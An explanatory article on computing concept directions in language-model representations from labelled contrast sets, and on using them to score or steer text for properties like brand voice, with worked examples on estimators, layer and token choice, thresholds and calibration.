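# Concept directions from labelled examples, and their use for brand voice, clinical appropriateness and other concepts beyond response quality

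## Concepts, representations and directions

A concept direction is a list of numbers, computed from labelled examples, that points from texts without some property towards texts with it. It is a direction in the numerical space that a language model uses to represent text. Researchers and companies use such directions to score new text for the property or to push a model's output towards it.

A company might want to score new customer-service replies for brand voice without asking an editor. If its editors have already approved 200 replies as on-brand and rejected 200 others, it can run those 400 replies through a language model, collect the numbers that the model computes for each one, and find the direction in which the approved replies differ from the rejected ones. A new reply's score is how far it lies in that direction. The 400 labelled replies are the contrast set, and all of the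 direction's information about the brand comes from them.

### From a text to a vector

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with an identifying number. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example in which "cat" becomes 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that each mix in information from other tokens in the text, so "bank" has a different vector in a letter about a mortgage than in one about a river. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token that might come next.

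A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe it as a running sum of the token's input vector and what each of the model's internal blocks has added, through that layer. Hidden states in GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, have 1,600 numbers, and those in newer models have several thousand. A layer's representation space is the set of all vectors that could occur there.

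A reply has many tokens and a model has dozens of layers, so anyone computing a direction has to choose which tokens and which layer to read. The last token is a common choice because by that point the model has processed the whole text. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the highest score over all tokens did in all three models they tried. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of sentiment in which both reading and steering worked best in the middle layers and weakened towards the final layers.

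Companies that only want scores can take a simpler route and use an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, called a sentence embedding. Some providers sell this as a service. A direction scores a sentence embedding the same way it scores a hidden state. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of directions in patients' written queries, compares four embedding models with vectors of 3,072 to 5,376 numbers. An ordinary embedding model does not generate text, so it has no text output to steer.

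### Measuring along a direction

The arithmetic is easiest to see with two numbers in place of several thousand. Suppose the on-brand direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, which makes it a unit vector. A reply sits at (2, 1). To get the dot product of the two, multiply the matching entries and add:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

A reply at (2, 1) has a projection score of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 on the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). This is the distance from the origin to the point where a perpendicular from (2, 1) meets the line along u. A reply at (1, −2) scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, which puts it on the off-brand side. Differences at right angles to u don't affect the score, so a reply at (2.8, 0.4) also scores 2.0, though it may be about a different product or in a different language.

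Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only the angle between them. It is about 0.89 for both (2, 1) and (4, 2), which point the same way, but the projection score doubles from 2.0 to 4.0 because the second vector is twice as long. The two measures can therefore rank a set of replies differently, unless every vector has the same length. *CG-Probes* rescales all its embeddings to length 1, so its projection scores and cosines are equal.

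Scoring this way takes very little compute. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) scores each candidate answer to a factual question with one run of the model and one dot product. Its direction reached an AUROC of 0.693 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is therefore chance, and 0.693 is useful but far from reliable.

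Many papers use the term "probe" for a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's representations without changing the model. The weights of a linear probe form a direction. Subtracting the average representation of the rejected replies from that of the approved replies gives another direction, called the difference in means, which may differ from the probe's.

### The linear representation hypothesis

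The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that many human-understandable concepts correspond to directions in a model's representation space. There is no guarantee that any given direction will match something an editor would recognise. One vector can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that scores high on "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn". A customer-service reply would likewise have a position on formality, warmth and topic, as well as on brand voice if brand voice has a direction.

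Several findings support the linear representation hypothesis. Linear probes have repeatedly recovered concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness, and adding the matching vectors has often changed models' behaviour. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also gives a proof, within a simplified model of language, that training on next-token prediction promotes linear representations. However, Lee and colleagues list concepts with other shapes. For example, days of the week lie on a circle, and some recurrent networks encode token position in concentric shells.

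The counterexamples refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction. The weak version, that some are, is consistent with the counterexamples, but Lee and colleagues object that hardly any finding could refute it. The company with 400 replies also can't use the weak version to determine whether brand voice has a direction.

### How the idea developed

The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, could complete analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" seemed to work as a gender direction. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction and removed it from the embeddings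 of words that should be gender-neutral.

Early results were less consistent than the famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Word pairs can also be ambiguous. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that "king" and "queen" could stand for male and female, for words beginning with k and q, or for neighbouring cards in a deck. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) used contrasting seed words to compute directions for two features of style, formality and complexity. They found that this method did not always work well, and that adding human ratings of where words fall on the scale improved it markedly.

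Vision researchers also found concept directions. They could make a generated face smile by moving its internal vector in one direction. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), another name for a concept direction, to explain the predictions of image classifiers. *ctELM* (2026) applies the technique to descriptions of clinical trials. It describes how to construct a CAV by training a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from other examples, then taking the vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary.

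With large language models the concepts became more abstract. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, credits Marks and Tegmark (2023) with a "truth direction" that separated true from false statements across diverse topics. Others reported directions for sentiment, humour and political ideology. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used directions to change a model's output. They ran a pair of contrasting prompts through GPT-2-XL, subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added the difference back in while the model generated text. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions of an unrelated opening sentence contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. Their examples also covered sentiment and style. By 2025 the approach was called representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges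 of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, describes it as identifying how a model represents a concept, then using that knowledge to control the model.

### Reading, use and steering

Going from reading a concept to controlling it is less straightforward than the two-step description suggests. Suppose the company's direction separates approved from rejected replies in a fresh batch. This shows that the representation contains the information and that a linear function can extract it. That the model uses this information when it writes its own replies is a separate claim. A third claim, about steering, is that adding the direction to the model's hidden states will make its replies more on-brand, ideally without other effects.

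*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested how far a model's representation of a concept can be used to control its behaviour. The paper studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett used 756 matched pairs of prompts to compute a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, that separated settled outcomes from paper ones. The direction also separated them in new prompts that a different model had written.

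They next asked the model to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Wagers were about 84 francs higher per standard deviation of projection score, but the difference fell to 5 francs, indistinguishable from zero, once they controlled for features of the prompts such as subject and amount. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in score and the change in wager was 0.07. Steering towards "settled" at four strengths raised the average wager by between 7 and 15 francs, but steering the opposite way also raised it, by 12, and the median change was zero every time. Because they tested only one small model and one rather subtle concept, the results do not show that readable directions usually fail to steer. They do show that a good probe is not enough to infer that a direction controls the model's behaviour.

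Even when reading and steering both succeed, the best direction for reading may not be the best for steering. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions ranging from one tuned to separate the two classes to the difference in means, and tested each for reading and for steering at a fixed level of side effects. For truthfulness and sentiment, directions nearer the difference in means worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

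There is a mathematical reason to expect a split like this. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object stored in the same format. In the two-number example, suppose we double the first number of every representation, as if switching units, so that the reply at (2, 1) moves to (4, 1). To keep giving that reply a score of 2.0, a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) must halve its first weight and become (0.3, 0.8). A steering vector is a displacement between points, so its first number must double along with theirs. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved that with a suitably redefined dot product, the same direction can be used for both reading and steering. But, as Lee and colleagues note, the proof covers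 only a model's last layer, and people mostly steer at the middle layers.

Use is the hardest of the three claims to establish. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) predicted human preferences from the hidden states of LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare texts. They also changed the judges' verdicts by editing those states mid-run, but they decline to claim that the judges relied on the preference information without such edits. This may not matter much for the company. A score needs only reading, and a tool that rewrites drafts in the house voice needs steering. Neither requires knowing how the model behaves without intervention.

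### Response quality as a precedent

The case for reading judgments from a model's internal signals is strongest for the general quality of a response. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that ratings derived from a judge's internal signals, including those from linear probes, matched or surpassed its prompted ratings. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that small models hold usable evaluative signals even when the text they generate is poor. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on their hidden states reached 84.6%. The probes' figure fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features.

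Changing the labels may not be enough to make the method work for other concepts, because its advantage has limits even within response quality. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no gain from reading the hidden states on two tasks in which the judge scored a single answer against a rubric instead of choosing between two. Scoring one reply at a time against a house style looks much more like those tasks than like choosing between two answers.

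Lee and colleagues argue that evidence of a direction for one concept is not evidence of a direction for another, and that any such claim holds only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. Small changes in the definition can greatly affect how well a linear probe works. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the standpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The frequency of a relation in the training data may also matter. One study in the survey found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

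Both findings apply to brand voice. Judgements of good and bad answers are common throughout training data, but one company's voice may hardly appear there, and the editors' notion of "on-brand" may not match any distinction the model represents. Brand voice also lacks a clear opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that many natural concepts have no natural contrast in the way that male has female. The 200 rejected replies may well each have failed for a different reason.

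## From labelled examples to a direction

To compute a concept direction, researchers define the concept, collect a contrast set, and choose a layer and a token position. They then run the examples through the model, save the resulting vectors, fit a direction to them, and check it on held-out examples. This takes little computation. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that a team led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan needed fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on one graphics processor to find and steer a concept. Choosing the examples takes more care, because no fitting method can separate two features that always occur together in the examples.

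### Defining the concept

A direction runs from the negative examples to the positive ones, so the negatives define the concept as much as the positives do. Subtracting the average formal email from the average casual one gives a direction from formal to casual. If the negatives are legal contracts instead, the direction also includes whatever else distinguishes emails from contracts.

Using many reference groups makes a direction less dependent on any one of them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average of all the concepts in its dataset. Its direction for anger, for example, starts from the average over several basic emotions rather than from neutral text.

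The definition also has to be clear enough that two people labelling the same text independently would mostly agree. Random mistakes do limited damage, and less than consistent ones. If labellers put a random 10% of each of two equal groups in the wrong group, the difference between the group averages shrinks by 20% but keeps its direction. But if an editor rejects every long reply, whatever its voice, the direction shifts towards brevity, and more labels from that editor won't correct this.

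### Collecting the contrast set

The easiest contrast set to collect is an unpaired one, in which the positive and negative texts are not matched to each other. Many organisations already have one in their records. The texts are real, so they resemble those the direction will later be used to score. However, the two groups may differ in topic, style or length as well as in the concept, and the difference between their averages will reflect all of these.

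Xenos and colleagues measured how much a direction suffers when its training examples come mostly from one topic. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and sorted the training instructions into five topic groups. For each concept they built one training set with the natural mix of topics and another of the same size with about 90% of the examples from one group. In the skewed sets, the direction they computed from averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it was mostly a topic direction. Its steering score, which combines the concept, fluency and instruction-following on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306. Removing the topic component afterwards, using topic labels, raised the score to 0.583. A 90% skew is extreme, but a company whose rejected replies came mostly from the refunds team might get close to it.

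Minimal pairs avoid the problem because the two texts in each pair differ only in the concept. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, generated 100 pairs for each concept from fixed templates, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They subtracted one hidden state from the other within each pair and averaged the 100 differences. This average always equals the difference between the two group averages, so pairing doesn't change the formula, but it matches the content of the groups so that whatever the two texts in a pair share cancels out.

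Pairing also reduces noise. If a feature has variance σ² in each group and correlation ρ between the two members of a pair, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 pairs give as precise an estimate as 1,000 unpaired positives and 1,000 unpaired negatives.

Real texts rarely come in minimal pairs, so someone has to write or edit them, and an edit can change more than the concept. A warmer version of a reply, for example, is often longer. Zeng and colleagues also made image pairs by editing one picture towards both ends of a concept. They inspected every pair by hand and had to regenerate fewer than 5% of the edits. Their text templates are even less likely to change anything besides the concept, but a direction from four-word sentences may not carry over to a 200-word reply.

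A compromise is to keep the two groups separate but match them on the features that would most obviously differ. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, review this approach for image classifiers. If a watermark occurs mostly in photos of smiling people, they would compute its direction from examples with and without the watermark in a single class, such as smiling faces. The smile then can't affect the direction, if both sets represent the class fairly. The equivalent for text is to compare positives and negatives that answer the same kind of question.

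If the labels are ratings, for instance from 1 to 5, we can use the whole scale or keep only the extremes. People tend to agree more on the extremes than on the middle, and dropping the middle loses little precision. If 400 texts are spread evenly over the five ratings and a feature rises steadily with the rating, using only the 160 texts rated 1 or 5 retains about 89% of the signal-to-noise ratio of using all 400. A greater risk is that the extremes are unusual in other ways. If the texts rated 1 are mostly rude, the direction will be largely about rudeness and may be bad at ranking texts rated 3 and 4.

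Graded labels keep the middle of the scale. Delzer and Bender give a formula that works for them, though they apply it to yes-or-no labels:

v = cov(x, q) / var(q)

Here x is the representation and q the label. Each entry of v is the slope of a line that predicts one of the representation's numbers from q. When q is always 0 or 1, v is exactly the difference in means. Erk and Apidianaki got better results by adding human ratings, which suggests that the extra information is useful for style. Belkin's team also fitted a direction to product reviews rated from one to five stars. By varying how strongly they added it, they could get two models to write reviews with moderate ratings as well as the highest and lowest. However, the slope formula assumes that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5, which labellers may not have intended.

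### Choosing a layer and a token position

The researchers run each example through the model with the same surrounding prompt and save its hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so saving one token's hidden states at every layer for 400 texts produces about 52 million numbers. These fit easily on a laptop, so there is little reason to choose a layer in advance.

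Researchers don't use a standard layer. Xenos and colleagues steer at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 21 in the similarly sized Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Delzer and Bender write that image researchers usually choose a deeper layer, where high-level concepts tend to be easier to separate, but that some concepts are clearer in shallower layers. Zeng and colleagues compared ranges of layers starting about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each model. Steering across a range had a stronger effect than steering at a single layer, and the best range depended on the model.

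The main alternative to reading the last token is to average the hidden states over all the tokens, as Xenos and colleagues do with their prompts. An average is less sensitive to how a text ends, but it dilutes a concept that shows in only a few words.

For text, Zeng and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token, and they wrote their templates so that the word for the concept comes last. In "a person is happy", they read the state at "happy". This makes the signal strong, but it may also tie the direction to the word itself. An ordinary reply has no such word for the concept, and its final token is often a full stop or part of a signature. Adding a fixed closing phrase to every example, such as a question about the concept, gives them all the same final token. Every text that the direction scores must then end with the same phrase.

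### Fitting a direction

The simplest estimator is the difference in means:

Δ = m₊ − m₋

Here m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the positives and the negatives. There is nothing to tune, and the result depends only on these two averages, so how much the examples vary around them has no effect.

Logistic regression trains a classifier. It models the probability that a text with representation x is positive as

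P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and finds the weights w and the constant b that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Implementations usually add a penalty on large weights. The vector w, scaled to length 1, is the direction. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also learns weights, but it looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference in means for the variation within each group:

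w = Σ⁻¹Δ

The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each number in the representation among texts with the same label, and its other entries measure how pairs of numbers vary together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, reduces the weight of features that vary a lot among texts with the same label.

Principal component analysis (PCA) of pair differences takes pairs of one positive and one negative example and subtracts one from the other, giving differences d₁, d₂, and so on. The direction is the unit vector v that maximizes (d₁·v)² + (d₂·v)² + …, the sum of the squared projections. This is the line along which the pairs differ most, whether or not the difference comes from the labelled concept.

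These methods use the labels to different degrees. Logistic regression, SVMs and LDA need the label of every example. The difference in means does too, to form the two groups, though papers sometimes call it unsupervised because it doesn't train anything to predict the labels. PCA of pair differences needs labels only to put a positive and a negative example in each pair and to decide which direction along the resulting line is positive. Reversing any of the differences doesn't change the line, because their squares stay the same.

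*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) sorts probes for truthfulness into those that use the geometry of the representations, such as SVMs and the difference in means, and those that fit probabilities to the labels, such as logistic regression. The two families can give the same direction. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that when both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression on average finds the direction Σ⁻¹Δ, the same as LDA. In practice, the two differ because of limited data, penalties, and groups that aren't normally distributed.

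LDA is difficult to use with limited data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has more than eight million distinct entries. With only 400 examples, it has no inverse, because there are thousands of directions in which the examples don't vary within the groups. People usually fix this by adding a constant to the diagonal, using Σ + λI in place of Σ, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). When λ is very large, the result is almost the difference in means, so tuning λ means choosing a point between the two methods.

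### Worked example: voice and length

Suppose that a model represents each reply with only two numbers, voice and length. Approved replies average 2 units higher on voice than rejected ones, but they are also 3 units longer, so Δ = (2, 3). The cosine between the difference in means and the voice axis is

2 / √(2² + 3²) = 0.55

A direction that followed voice alone would have a cosine of 1. This one points more towards length than towards voice.

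The LDA direction depends on how much the replies vary within each group. Say that voice has a variance of 1 and length a variance of 9, with no correlation between them, so that Σ = diag(1, 9). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then divides each difference by its variance:

w = (2/1, 3/9) = (2, 0.33)

The cosine with the voice axis rises to 0.99. It looks as if LDA has found the concept and discarded the correlated feature.

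The improvement came from the variances, though. If both features have a variance of 1, then Σ = I and LDA returns (2, 3), and the cosine is 0.55, as before. If voice has a variance of 9 and length a variance of 1, LDA returns (0.22, 3) and the cosine drops to 0.07. LDA gives more weight to the feature that varies less within the groups, whether or not it is the one the editors meant. This last case may well be the realistic one, since a model can easily represent length precisely and voice only roughly.

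PCA of pair differences does badly here even with the favourable variances. If the pairs are random, the direction has a cosine of only 0.26 with the voice axis, because two random replies differ mostly in length.

Fixing the examples works better. If the company selects approved and rejected replies with the same average length, then Δ = (2, 0), and the difference in means lies exactly on the voice axis. So does the LDA direction, as long as voice and length are uncorrelated within the groups. Matching the averages isn't enough for PCA, because two random replies can still differ in length. With a length variance of 9 in each group, the squared difference between an approved and a rejected reply averages 18 for length and only 6 for voice, so the top component is the length axis. PCA gives the voice axis if the two replies in every pair have the same length.

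### Worked example: a better classifier and a worse vector

Matching the averages doesn't settle which vector to use. Suppose now that the company has matched the lengths and that Δ = (1, 0). Both features have a variance of 1, but within each group they have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because longer replies have more room for the brand's phrases. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and LDA gives

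w = Σ⁻¹Δ = (2.78, −2.22)

There is a large negative weight on length, although approved and rejected replies are equally long on average.

The negative weight on length improves the classifier. Separation is the distance between the two group averages along a direction, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. On the voice axis alone, it is 1. Some of the variation in voice within a group is predictable from length, and subtracting 0.8 times the length removes that part. This leaves a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6, so the separation rises to 1/0.6 = 1.67. If the groups follow normal distributions, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

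The vector w is a poor choice to add to hidden states. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.78, −0.62), so each unit step along it raises voice by 0.78 and shortens the reply by 0.62, even though the approved replies were never shorter than the rejected ones. The number for length was useful only for cancelling noise in the number for voice, which does not help turn a rejected reply into an approved one. Adding the difference in means, (1, 0), changes only voice.

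Delzer and Bender describe the same problem in image research, where Pahde and colleagues argue that classifier weights can be a poor match for a concept's actual direction when the data are noisy. They propose the covariance formula given above for graded labels and call the result a pattern concept activation vector. In their experiments, it followed the concept better than the classifier weights did on noisy data. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's steering results, which also favoured directions near the difference in means. A company that wants to both score and rewrite replies may therefore need a separate vector for each task, built from the same 400 examples.

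Xenos and colleagues try to keep the difference in means while filtering out the features that vary for other reasons. Besides the target concept, their method needs labelled examples of several others. For each concept they compute a scatter matrix, S, which records how its examples spread around the average of all the concepts. They then form

A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts)

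where r sets how heavily to penalise variation that the other concepts share. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target varies much more than the others do. The method keeps only the part of the target's average that lies along them, typically using a few dozen.

In the skewed-topic experiment, this filter reduced the cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071, and the steering score recovered to 0.543 without any topic labels. When tuned for each concept, the method also beat six other steering methods in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks. With one fixed setting it was less dominant, and for personality traits it did worse than an existing method on two of the three models. It also can't separate the target concept from a feature that occurs only with it. For example, if the only long replies in the dataset are among the approved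 examples, the method treats length as part of the concept.

### Checking on held-out examples

Only accuracy on new examples shows whether the direction has anything to do with the concept. When a representation has more numbers than there are training examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate those examples perfectly, whatever their labels. If 400 replies were labelled "approved" or "rejected" by coin toss, logistic regression on 4,096 numbers per reply would still classify all 400 correctly.

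The held-out examples should also be independent of the training set. Both halves of a minimal pair should go on the same side of the split, as should all drafts of the same reply. Otherwise, near-copies of training texts inflate the direction's test score. Holding out a whole topic, author or month makes the test harder and closer to real use.

Choosing the best of many layers inflates its score if the same held-out examples are used for both the choice and the score. With 40 positives and 40 negatives held out, an uninformative direction has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.065. If someone tries one such direction at each of 32 layers and reports the best, the expected AUROC is about 0.63 if the layers are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. The remedy is to use one set of held-out examples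 to choose the layer, token and estimator, and a separate set for the final score.

### Nonlinear predictors and several layers

All the estimators so far are linear or use simple averages. Belkin and Radhakrishnan's team used a nonlinear one, the recursive feature machine (RFM), to find directions. An RFM first fits a flexible function f that predicts the label from the representation, based on each text's similarity to the training examples. It then asks in which directions a small change to the representation would change the prediction most. To do this it computes the gradient of f at each example, multiplies it by its own transpose, and averages the results:

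M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The next round uses the matrix M to redefine the similarity between texts, so that differences along the directions that most affect the prediction count for more. After several rounds, the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue becomes the concept direction. For a linear function, the gradient is the same weight vector everywhere, and the procedure returns that vector. An RFM can therefore find the same direction as a linear probe, and it can also handle a label that depends nonlinearly on the representation.

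For detection, the team also combined all the layers instead of choosing one. They fitted directions at every layer, projected each text's hidden states onto them, and gave all the resulting scores to a second predictor. They tested this on harmful, toxic and untruthful content with three models. The best combination of layers beat the best single layer in seven of nine cases, by between 0.001 and 0.081 in F1, a measure of detection on which 1 is perfect. The clearest gains were for toxic chat messages. No predictor was best in every case, and linear regression was sometimes as good as the RFM, so combining layers seems to improve detection more reliably than the RFM's nonlinearity does. With only 400 examples, the second predictor can also overfit.

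For steering, the team built a benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and places that someone might love. A typical positive prompt instructs the model to act as someone afraid of marriage and comment on a general statement. The negative prompts use different statements and leave out the role. There are 400 statements, half with the role and half without.

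### Choosing tokens by attention

In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that results on this benchmark depended heavily on which token they read. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. With an RFM on Llama-3.1-8B, reading the opening marker gave a steering score of 74.5% for fears, against 10.3% for the closing marker. For moods, the closing marker did better, with 99.0% against 72.5%. Someone who tried only the closing marker could wrongly conclude that the model has no usable directions for fears.

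Choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers allows 4³² combinations, which is too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues use the model's attention weights to choose. When a layer mixes information from other tokens into a token's vector, these weights determine how much each one contributes, and they add up to 1. At each layer, the method selects whichever of the four final tokens gives the most weight to the words that describe the role. This assumes that a token that draws heavily on those words is a good place to look for the concept.

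The gains were large for every estimator. The table compares the closing marker, which the original benchmark used, with the best of the four fixed tokens and with selection by attention. Davarmanesh and colleagues report the scores as percentages, averaged over the five classes of concept on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Estimator | Closing marker | Best fixed token | Selected by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
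| RFM | 49.3 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| Difference in means | 42.1 | 49.4 | 74.4 |
| PCA of pair differences | 40.9 | 49.1 | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 55.1 | 69.7 |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 40.2 | 50.8 |

Part of the RFM's improvement from 49.3% to 78.2% comes from the weak starting point, since switching to the opening marker alone would have achieved 61.3%. In the table, the choice of estimator matters much less than the choice of token. The five estimators score within about 9 points of each other at the closing marker, while the RFM's score varies by 35 points across the four fixed tokens. With good tokens, the difference in means comes within 4 points of the RFM and beats both kinds of regression.

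Davarmanesh and colleagues then changed the labels. Telling a model to act as someone afraid of snakes should affect its answer about its greatest fear much more than its answer about the colour of the sky, yet both prompts would normally get the label 1. They replaced the 1 with the amount of attention the chosen token gives to the role, and left the negatives at 0. With these soft labels, the RFM's score rose from 78.2% to 94.8%, and linear regression's from 50.8% to 83.5%. In their standard form, the difference in means and PCA can't use soft labels, though the covariance formula would be a natural way to extend the difference in means to them.

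The effect was less consistent in larger models. Soft labels raised the score from 74.7% to 83.0% on Llama-3.3-70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% on Llama-3.1-70B. With three times as many examples, soft labels scored higher than ordinary labels on both models, though by less than a point on Llama-3.1-70B. Tripling the data with ordinary labels barely raised the score on one model and slightly lowered it on the other.

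They also used attention to choose layers, counting how often the chosen token's attention to the role was higher than chance would explain. In Llama-3.1-8B the counts were highest in layers 5 to 20, which fits the usual preference for middle layers. In larger models the counts were high in only a small part of the network, towards the front in Llama and towards the back in Qwen. On a sample of 25 concepts, steering the layers with the highest counts worked much better than steering those with the lowest. However, steering every layer worked best for the 8-billion-parameter model.

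All these percentages are somewhat generous because, for each question, Davarmanesh and colleagues tried several steering strengths and kept the best result. A company couldn't do this in live use without a judge for every reply. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed the concept, so an answer could presumably pass while being worse in other respects.

The method also needs a passage in the prompt that evokes the concept, because it measures attention to that passage. Ordinary labelled texts don't have one. The company with 400 approved and rejected replies could write an instruction describing its voice and compute a direction from prompts with and without it. The direction would come from the model's representation of that instruction, and the editors' decisions would be useful only for testing the direction.

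## Scoring text along a direction

A projection score has no units, so nobody can interpret a score of 2.0 without knowing what other replies score. The company with 400 labelled replies can rank new replies by score, flag those below a threshold, or convert each score into the probability that an editor would reject the reply. Ranking only requires the scores to put replies in the right order. A threshold also has to suit the mix of incoming replies, and a probability has to match how often editors reject replies.

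### Thresholds and base rates

Ranking is enough if the editors have time to check 50 replies a day, since they can read the 50 with the lowest scores. To flag replies automatically, the company needs a threshold. The midpoint between the average approved and the average rejected score is a natural choice when both groups are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, but neither condition is likely to hold in live use.

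Suppose 2% of live replies are off-brand, and a detector flags 90% of the off-brand replies (its sensitivity) and 10% of the on-brand ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 18 of the 20 that are off-brand and 98 of the 980 that are on-brand. Only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

This is a good detector by most standards. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same variance, its AUROC is about 0.965. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the positives are, so the problem doesn't show up in it. It doesn't show up on a balanced test set either, since 90% of the detector's alarms would be correct on 200 approved and 200 rejected replies.

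A stricter threshold could lower the false-positive rate to 1%, but sensitivity would fall to about 59%. The detector would then catch 12 of the 20 off-brand replies and raise about 10 false alarms, so 55% of its alarms would be correct. The looser threshold may still be better if an editor checks every alarm, because reading 116 replies to find 18 of the 20 off-brand ones is much quicker than reading all 1,000. If alarms block replies automatically, the looser threshold would wrongly block 98 replies, which is probably too many.

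### Turning scores into probabilities

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the replies assigned a 30% probability of being off-brand should turn out to be off-brand. A common way to convert projection scores into calibrated probabilities is to fit a logistic regression on held-out examples, with the score as its only input.

The resulting probability still depends on the mix of examples in the data. Suppose half the held-out replies are off-brand, but only 2% of live replies are. The odds before seeing the score are then 1 to 1 in the held-out data and 2 to 98 in live use. If a reply gets a 90% probability of being off-brand based on the held-out data, its odds are 9 to 1. For live use, we multiply 9 by 2/98 and get odds of about 0.18, or a probability of about 16%. This correction assumes that live off-brand replies resemble the labelled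 off-brand ones, and that the same is true of on-brand replies. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities distinguish off-brand replies from on-brand ones, because giving every live reply the same 2% probability would be perfectly calibrated.

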